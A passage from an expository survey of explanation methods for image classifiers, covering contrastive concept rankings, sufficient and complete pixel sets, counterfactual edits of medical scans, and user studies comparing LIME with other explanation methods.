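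The gradient of a class's probability already contrasts that class with the others. It is proportional to the gradient of the class's logit minus the average gradient of all the logits, weighted by the class probabilities. In the guitar picture, "acoustic guitar" would have a weight of 0.24 in that average and "Labrador" 0.21. An explanation of the probability of "electric guitar" therefore compares it mainly with its strongest rivals, but combines them into a single comparison.

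Pixels may also be the wrong units for distinguishing two similar breeds of dog. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, use concepts, meaning recurring patterns in the network's last layer before the logits. A factorisation algorithm extracts ten of them from pictures of the class to be explained, and people can get an idea of what each one stands for by looking at the parts of pictures where it is strong. The method then calculates how much each concept contributes to the difference between two logits.

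One of their examples compares "beagle" with "English foxhound", which ResNet50 often confuses. A concept that mattered a great deal for "beagle" in general mattered much less for this choice, because it also raised the logit for "English foxhound". Another concept that was active in pictures of beagles favoured "English foxhound". An explanation of "beagle" alone could easily have listed that concept as evidence for "beagle", like the guitar's body in the invented example. When "beagle" was compared with "Rhodesian ridgeback", which the network confuses with it less often, more of the concepts clearly supported "beagle".

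Visser and colleagues tested the rankings on 202 pairs of classes by removing the two highest-ranked concepts and measuring the change in the difference between the logits. This difference moved further in the expected direction than when they removed two random concepts. The contrastive ranking also did better than a ranking by general importance, especially for concepts that favoured the alternative class. They advise relying more on the order and direction of the contributions than on their size, because the ten concepts only roughly reproduce the network's activity.

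The concepts also come only from the class being explained, so the list leaves out any pattern that is typical of foxhounds but never occurs in pictures of beagles. For very similar breeds, the top concepts were less specific than one might hope. Removing them also changed how strongly the network distinguished dogs from everything else.

### Pixel sets that yield an alternative class

A search for sufficient sets can explain an alternative class by looking for a minimal set of pixels that, when shown alone, makes the classifier give that class. In the photograph with the tennis ball, segments 3, 4, 5 and 6 are sufficient for "Labrador retriever", with a confidence of 98 per cent. The network gave this class 0.04 per cent for the whole picture. A class can therefore get a tiny probability even when the picture contains substantial evidence for it, if the evidence for another class is stronger.

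There may be no sufficient set for an alternative class, since the whole picture does not produce that class. The invented guitar weights illustrate this, if one takes the surrogate as exact and considers only the two guitar classes. With everything hidden, "electric guitar" leads "acoustic guitar" by 0.05. Showing only the body of the guitar puts "acoustic guitar" ahead, at 0.19 against 0.16. The superpixels that favour "acoustic guitar" can reduce the lead by at most 0.09, so if "electric guitar" started with a lead of 0.10, no combination of superpixels would put "acoustic guitar" ahead.

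For a real classifier, one can restore the superpixels in order of how much they favour the alternative class and run the network after each step. If the class never ranks first, a different combination of superpixels might still put it there, so ruling out a sufficient set requires testing every mask. This is feasible with eight superpixels but not with 60.

Single pixels present the opposite problem. A picture of 50,176 pixels has so many subsets that some scattering of them might well produce a class unrelated to the picture. In Kelly and Chockler's photograph of a ladybug, a few extra pixels were enough to change the label to "eft". A target-class set is more convincing if it consists of whole segments, reaches a high confidence, and still produces the class with a different fill value.

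Such a set shows what the network could have taken for the alternative class, but not why the network didn't choose that class. Segments 3 to 6 are sufficient for "Labrador retriever" on their own, yet the full image also contains them and gets a different label. To find out what outweighed them, the user has to restore the other segments and see which ones change the label.

### The class that appears when pixels are hidden

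Instead of choosing an alternative class, the user can hide the pixels that the decision depends on and see which class the classifier outputs. A complete set suits this purpose because, by definition, hiding it changes the top class. When Kelly and Chockler hid the complete set in the ladybug photograph, the label changed to "leaf beetle". As with the colobus monkey relabelled "guenon", the new label matched the general kind of animal but not the exact one.

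Hiding the tennis ball, by contrast, changed the label to "golden retriever", a second object in the picture. A user can learn from the new label whether the hidden pixels only distinguished the original object from similar ones or contained all the evidence for it.

The class that appears is not necessarily the one with the second-highest probability. In the guitar picture, the second most probable class was "acoustic guitar", but hiding the whole guitar would remove the evidence for both guitar classes, and the network would probably classify the picture as "Labrador". Users therefore cannot use the method to ask about a particular class they have in mind.

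The fill value alone can also produce a new class, as with Jain and colleagues' flatworm and the crossword puzzle. "Leaf beetle" is plausible for a damaged picture of a ladybug, but that is weak evidence that the fill didn't cause it, because a network with many similar classes could produce a plausible one either way. It is safer to repeat the test with a second fill and check whether the same class appears.

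### When a class lost because something was missing

Hiding pixels can only remove what is in the picture, so it cannot add stripes to a horse to test whether the lack of stripes kept the classifier from labeling it "zebra".

This problem often arises with medical images. To find out why a network detected a tumour, a user can hide parts of the scan until the network no longer detects it. But if the network detected no tumour, there may be no such part to hide. Sufficient and complete sets are therefore less informative for a scan that the network classifies as healthy, according to *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*. A doctor would rather know what change to the scan would have made the network detect a tumour.

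The Contrastive Explanations Method, which Dhurandhar and colleagues introduced in 2018, describes each decision with two sets of features. The pertinent positives are a minimal set of features that is enough for the class, much like a minimal sufficient set. The pertinent negatives are a minimal set of features that must stay absent, because adding them would change the class. For a handwritten 4 with an open top, a pertinent negative might be the stroke that would close the top and turn it into a 9.

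This works well for digits because their background is black, so adding a feature means turning some black pixels white. A photograph has no such empty pixels. Adding stripes to a horse means replacing its coat, and the method needs a way to determine what the new pixels should look like. Nanavati and Prasad note that contrastive methods of this kind often need access to the training data or the model's internals.

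They also find the results hard to read. In one explanation of a 0, the pertinent positives and pertinent negatives partly overlap. The two can be consistent, because a region can contain both a stroke that the network needs and a gap that has to stay empty. But a user who sees the same area marked as both present and absent will need help interpreting it.

CoCoX, a 2020 method that Visser and colleagues describe, uses concepts instead of pixels. It looks for the smallest set of concepts whose removal or addition would change the prediction. It can therefore give an answer such as "add stripes", but only if the program has extracted stripes as a concept.

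### Editing a picture until the label changes

A counterfactual image is an edited copy of the picture that the classifier assigns to a different class. The edit can add things as well as remove them, so a counterfactual for the horse could have stripes. An edit of any size qualifies if it changes the label, but smaller edits make it easier to see what caused the change.

Most methods use a generative model to make the edits. The results can look very realistic, but the user relies on a second black box to explain the first. If the edited scan has a tumour, a different skull outline and slightly darker tissue, it isn't clear which change affected the classifier's output and which changes the generator made incidentally. Such models also need a lot of training data, which is often scarce in medicine. An older approach from 2019 copies regions from a picture of the other class into the original.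 This avoids inventing pixels, but an optimisation procedure chooses the regions, and it can still be unclear why copying a particular region changes the classification.

The medical work, from September 2026, builds counterfactuals out of sufficient and complete sets. It starts with a scan that the network has labelled healthy and a collection of scans that it has labelled diseased, for which ReX has already found the sets. The program then proceeds as follows:

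1. It finds the diseased scan that is most similar to the healthy one, pixel by pixel.
2. It takes the pixel values in that scan's sufficient or complete set, removes duplicates and sorts them.
3. It places a small rectangle on the healthy scan, at the position where the set is centred in the diseased one. A doctor can choose a different position.
4. It moves each pixel in the rectangle a step towards the nearest value on the list and runs the network again.
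5. If the label stays the same, it takes larger steps, and if that fails, it tries a larger rectangle. It gives up on a rectangle when the picture has changed by more than a set limit.
6. Once the label changes, it can smooth the edges of the edited area.

The program transfers only the values of the pixels, not their arrangement, so the resulting patch has the brightness of a tumour but not its shape or texture. A radiologist might find the patch unconvincing, but the aim is to test the classifier, and it is useful to know whether a vague bright patch is enough for a diagnosis. In one example, the network had missed a real tumour, and the counterfactual showed how small a change would have made the network report one.

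The tests covered 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin lesions that the networks had labelled negative, rightly or wrongly. A counterfactual counted as a success only if it changed the label and stayed within a certain distance of the original. One of the distance measures, LPIPS, uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to people.

| Pictures | Success with complete sets | LPIPS limit |
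|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 85% | 0.25 |
| Skin lesions | 67% | 0.48 |

At these and smaller distances, complete sets did better than sufficient sets, two generative methods, and pasting a set from the diseased scan into the healthy one. For skin lesions, the generative methods and pasting succeeded more often when larger changes were allowed, but some of their pictures hardly showed the same patient. Pasting replaced entire lesions, and one generative model turned many different scans into nearly the same picture.

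The comparison depends on how much one values closeness. The method stops at the first small change that works, so a test with a tight distance limit favours it, much as the test of area favours ReX. Its success also depends on the collection of diseased scans, because it cannot use pixel values from a kind of tumour that is missing from the collection. The work leaves open whether doctors find such pictures useful.

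A counterfactual image shows one change that would have been enough to change the label. As with sufficient sets, there may be many others. If adding stripes changes the label from "horse" to "zebra", the network responds to stripes, but a shorter mane or a savannah background might have changed the label too.

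## What people learn from the highlighted pixels

Someone who looks at an explanation may spot that the classifier relies on the wrong cue, get better at predicting its answers, understand one of its mistakes, or feel satisfied. People can be satisfied with an explanation but learn very little from it. Most studies measure only one or two of these outcomes, and a good result on one is weak evidence for the others.

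### The snow behind the wolves

The best-known test of LIME with people measured whether they could spot a classifier relying on a wrong cue. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a logistic regression on features from an early layer of the Inception network to tell wolves from huskies. They used only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

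The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's labels but no explanations. Eight labels were right, but the classifier had labeled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers independently, and a majority decided whether a student had mentioned snow or the background.

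| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 of the 15 students who had missed the snow noticed it after seeing the explanations. This is a large effect, even for a sample that Ribeiro and colleagues call small. However, no control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and the classifier's two mistakes both suggested that it relied on snow, so a second look alone might have helped some students. The fall in trust was justified here, but the study didn't include a sound classifier for comparison, and LIME's maps might have lowered trust in a good classifier too.

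An experiment with text comes closer to testing this. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to choose between two classifiers that separated texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. One had learned from clues such as email headers, and was more accurate on test data from the same source (94.0 against 88.6 per cent) but less accurate on new websites (57.3 against 69.0 per cent). With explanations from LIME, people were good at picking the classifier that did better on the websites. But words are easier to judge than pixels, since people can easily see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion.

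### Why a highlight on the animal would have taught less

The highlighted snow was easy to learn from because it was not part of the animal. People expect a wolf classifier to rely on pixels showing the wolf, so highlighted snow contradicts that expectation, and they can name the problem in one word, "snow".

An example with invented figures shows how much such a highlight can change a viewer's mind. Suppose the viewer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the classifier uses the snow and an 80 per cent chance that it uses the animal. Suppose also that LIME highlights the snow 90 per cent of the time when the classifier uses the snow and 5 per cent of the time when it uses the animal, and that LIME highlights the animal the rest of the time. Seeing the snow highlighted should then raise the viewer's estimate that the classifier uses the snow from 20 to 82 per cent, while seeing the animal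 highlighted should lower it to about 3 per cent.

When the highlight covers the whole animal, the classifier is less likely to be relying on the background, but the highlight doesn't show how the classifier uses the animal. The map looks the same whether the classifier needs to see every part of a dog or can recognise one from any single part, so a viewer who assumed that it recognises the whole animal will keep assuming so.

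Even the reassurance about the background depends on the fill value. The 2016 version of LIME fills hidden regions with grey, which removes snow. The later default fills each region with its mean colour, which leaves smooth snow nearly white. With that default, LIME might have given the snow little weight, and the students might have seen the wolf highlighted.

A minimal sufficient set for "wolf" would probably have been a patch of snow, which is just as easy to understand. The "husky" answers would have been harder to explain, because the classifier gave them whenever there was no snow. If it also labels a plain grey picture "husky", the minimal sufficient set for all of those answers is empty. An empty set would be correct, but few students would have known how to interpret it.

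### Predicting the classifier's answers

Noticing one bad cue is easier than predicting what a classifier will do next. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) therefore tested whether people could predict a classifier's answers after studying explanations of other answers. It used three collections of pictures, one of huskies and wolves, one of leaves, and one from ImageNet. For each collection, 240 people, 30 in each of eight conditions, trained on five pictures and were tested on seven new ones, according to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025). For huskies and wolves, half of the classifier's answers in the test were wrong, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). A participant who just named the animal would therefore have done no better than chance.

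Some participants saw uninformative explanations, to test whether any explanation would make people pay more attention. These explanations made them worse at predicting the classifier's output than participants who saw none. A LIME map from a surrogate that fits badly may also be largely uninformative, so showing it could be worse than showing nothing.

Shitole and colleagues tested whether seeing several sufficient sets helps people predict how a network responds when parts of a picture are missing. They arranged the sets in a diagram called a structured attention graph. The top of the graph shows three sets of patches that each reach 90 per cent of the network's original confidence. Below each set, the graph shows smaller versions with one patch removed and the network's confidence for each, so the user can see how much every patch matters in that combination.

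Sixty engineering students saw ten photographs, each in two partly covered versions, and predicted which version would get the higher confidence score from the network. They answered once without an explanation and once with one. One group saw the graphs, one saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM, and one saw heatmaps from I-GOS, another white-box method. Students with the graphs got 8.6 of the ten questions right on average, compared with 5.3 for Grad-CAM and 5.4 for I-GOS. Guessing would give 5, so the heatmaps helped very little with this task. Students with the graphs were also less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, while students with heatmaps were about equally confident in both. The graphs took longer to read than the heatmaps.

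The test suited the graphs, because they list the network's confidence for partly covered versions of the same picture. Students could also click on an answer to highlight the sets that overlapped with it. Forty more students used reduced versions of the graph. Those who saw only the sufficient sets, without the smaller versions below them, scored significantly lower than those who had the full graph, and so did those who could not click. A sufficient set shows that certain patches are enough, but the questions were often about what happens when some of those patches are missing.

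The pilot study in *LIMEtree* compared its decision trees with LIME, using eight participants, six of whom had a background in machine learning. Each picture had three segments, each containing one object, such as a cat, a dog or a ball. Participants judged whether the presence of one object raised, lowered or did not affect the network's confidence in another. They answered six questions with each method and got 25 per cent more right with the trees, but all eight rated LIME easy or very easy to use and the trees difficult or very difficult.

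Sokol and Flach conclude that the participants were overconfident about LIME. That goes a little far, since people can find a map easy to read without being sure of their answers. The result is still striking because LIME's maps did contain an answer to each question. For example, the map for "golden retriever" gives the cat's segment a weight whose sign shows whether the cat helps or hurts that prediction. Some participants may have misread the maps, or LIME's averages may have had the wrong sign.

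### LIME against counterfactual images

*GANterfactual* compared LIME with counterfactual images, which are X-rays edited to change a classifier's answer from pneumonia to healthy or the reverse. The study used data from 118 people, only eight of whom had experience in health care. Each saw 12 X-rays with one type of explanation: LIME's five most important superpixels, a heatmap from a white-box method called layer-wise relevance propagation, or a counterfactual image. For each X-ray, they predicted the classifier's diagnosis, which was wrong half the time, and then learned what it was.

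People shown counterfactual images predicted the diagnoses better than people shown LIME explanations, by 1.55 standard deviations, which is very large for a study of this kind. They were also more satisfied, by 0.64 standard deviations, and better at describing what the classifier relied on, by 0.66.

The prediction task itself probably explains part of the advantage of counterfactual images. A counterfactual image always shows the opposite diagnosis, so if the edited lungs look clearer than the original, the classifier must have diagnosed pneumonia in the original. LIME marked much the same regions for both diagnoses, because the classifier relied on cloudiness, and clear and cloudy areas occur in the same places. The participants' descriptions are better evidence of learning, since they wrote them after the prediction task. Those who had used LIME often mentioned organs or regions, such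 as the abdomen, instead of the cloudiness.

People who had used LIME understood the classifier less well than those who had seen counterfactual images, but trusted it about as much. In the husky study, by contrast, LIME's maps lowered people's trust in a classifier that didn't deserve it.

Other comparisons are too small to support firm conclusions. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) reviews a study that found the concept-based method CoCoX better than LIME and several other methods. The study divided 60 non-experts and 20 experts into ten groups each, so only two experts used each method, and it tested them on five pictures.

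Nobody appears to have compared LIME with minimal sufficient sets by giving people one or the other for the same classifier. The study by Shitole and colleagues comes closest, but it didn't include LIME, and its best results came from graphs that contain much more than sufficient sets. Newer tools that search for such sets, including ReX, seem to have no published user tests from 2025 or 2026. It is therefore unknown whether the smaller sets that ReX finds help anyone understand a classifier better.

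### Naming an object from a few regions

Schuessler and Weiß (2019), in *Minimalistic Explanations*, tested whether people could recognise an object from only the few image regions used to label it. They photographed seven everyday objects and used LIME to find the regions that supported the Inception v3 network's label for each. Four volunteers labelled the same photographs and marked the regions they thought most relevant. Schuessler and Weiß then cut the regions out of paper and smoothed the edges.

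Twenty researchers took part in this pilot study, and 15 returned their questionnaires. They first saw one cut-out of each object, made either by a person or with LIME, and tried to name the object. They succeeded 75.64 per cent of the time when the cut-out explained a correct label and 18.52 per cent when it explained a wrong one. These figures combine the human and LIME cut-outs, so they don't show whether people or LIME chose better regions.

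The participants then saw both cut-outs next to the original photograph and rated how much they would trust the classifier if an algorithm had made each one. Cut-outs made by people averaged 3.83, which is 28 per cent higher than the 2.99 for those made with LIME. The paper's abstract gives 79 per cent, but that figure matches the difference between the averages for correct and wrong labels, 3.89 and 2.17.

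This study measured recognition and trust, not whether participants understood the network. Schuessler and Weiß also do not report whether the network gave the same label when given only the cut-out regions, so the regions may not have been sufficient. Some participants noticed that people had focused on an object's overall shape, while LIME had highlighted distinctive patterns in small areas. One person who mistook a bottle opener for a key circled nearly the whole object because the arrangement of its parts had mattered, a reason that no small set of regions could have shown.

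### Ratings of how helpful an explanation seems

Tan and colleagues asked people to rate LIME against GLIME, their more stable alternative, on a scale of 1 to 5. Ten people rated explanations of correct predictions, and ten rated explanations of wrong ones.

| Predictions | What people rated | LIME | GLIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | how well the explanation matched their intuition | 2.96 | 3.37 |
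| Wrong | how much it helped them understand the mistake | 2.33 | 3.42 |

GLIME scored higher than LIME on seven of the ten correctly classified pictures and on all ten misclassified ones. The gap for mistakes is large, but Tan and colleagues didn't test whether people had found the reason for a mistake. If they ran LIME with the same narrow kernel as in their stability tests, its weights may have been largely random, and the low ratings would be weak evidence about LIME with suitable settings.

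People also explain a network's mistakes differently from programs that search for the smallest edit. Delaney and colleagues asked 42 people to edit handwritten digits that a network had misread, such as a 5 it had taken for a 3, so that the network would classify them correctly. People made larger changes than the programs did, and their digits looked more like typical examples of the correct class. This suggests that a minimal explanation may feel incomplete to people, although the explanations people produce are not necessarily the ones that would teach them most about a network.

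The method in *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) divides a picture into shapes instead of superpixels. The researchers showed 43 people only the highlighted parts of photographs and asked them to name the object. People were right most often with Grad-CAM, at 91.7 per cent, compared with 89.7 per cent with MorphoSHAP. But when they chose the explanation that was easiest to interpret, they picked MorphoSHAP 60.1 per cent of the time and Grad-CAM least often, at 15.2 per cent.

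Prabhakaran and colleagues call the naming task forward simulation, but that term usually refers to predicting a model's output, which is a different skill from naming the object. A program that outlined the main object without running the classifier would probably do well at this task, and perhaps in the vote too.

Expert ratings have a similar weakness. In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025), a radiologist with over ten years of experience scored explanations of 60 chest X-rays from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM mostly scored 0, and the radiologist noted that such maps often marked clear parts of the lungs or areas outside them. These results may mean that the explanations were wrong, or that the classifier was using the wrong parts of the X-ray. A highlight on the snow behind a husky would also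 score 0 on this scale, although it was what the students needed to see.

### Easy to accept or close to the model

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a person, and faithful if it reflects what the model does. A map that highlights the whole object almost always seems plausible. In the pilot for *GANterfactual*, the ten participants often assumed that the classifier reasoned as they did, so in the main study the researchers asked participants for their own diagnosis before asking for the classifier's. Someone who already believes that a network recognises dogs as people do can read a highlighted dog as confirmation, even if the network needs only an ear.

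A tiny sufficient set is harder to misread in this way, because the classifier produced its output with every other pixel hidden. But people may learn nothing from it. Carter and colleagues' participants could seldom name pictures reduced to 5 per cent of their pixels. An explanation that its user cannot read has no practical value, however faithful it is, which is a good reason to prefer recognisable segments.

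People's preference for a map is not a good reason to choose it. The pilot for *LIMEtree* and the study by Shitole and colleagues both found that people did better with the explanation that took more effort. Both studies were small and asked questions that favoured detail, but they are among the few that checked people's answers against the classifier's behaviour.

The way a small set is displayed may also matter. Carter and colleagues' participants saw the remaining pixels on their own. If the same pixels were marked on the full photograph, viewers could see where they were, even if they couldn't recognise a traffic light in a few blue pixels that all lie in the sky. That would help with cues outside the object, such as the snow. If the small set were on the object itself, such as a dog's ear, the viewer might still conclude that the ear is indispensable. To prevent this, the display would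 have to include other sufficient sets, or show that the label stays the same when the ear is hidden.
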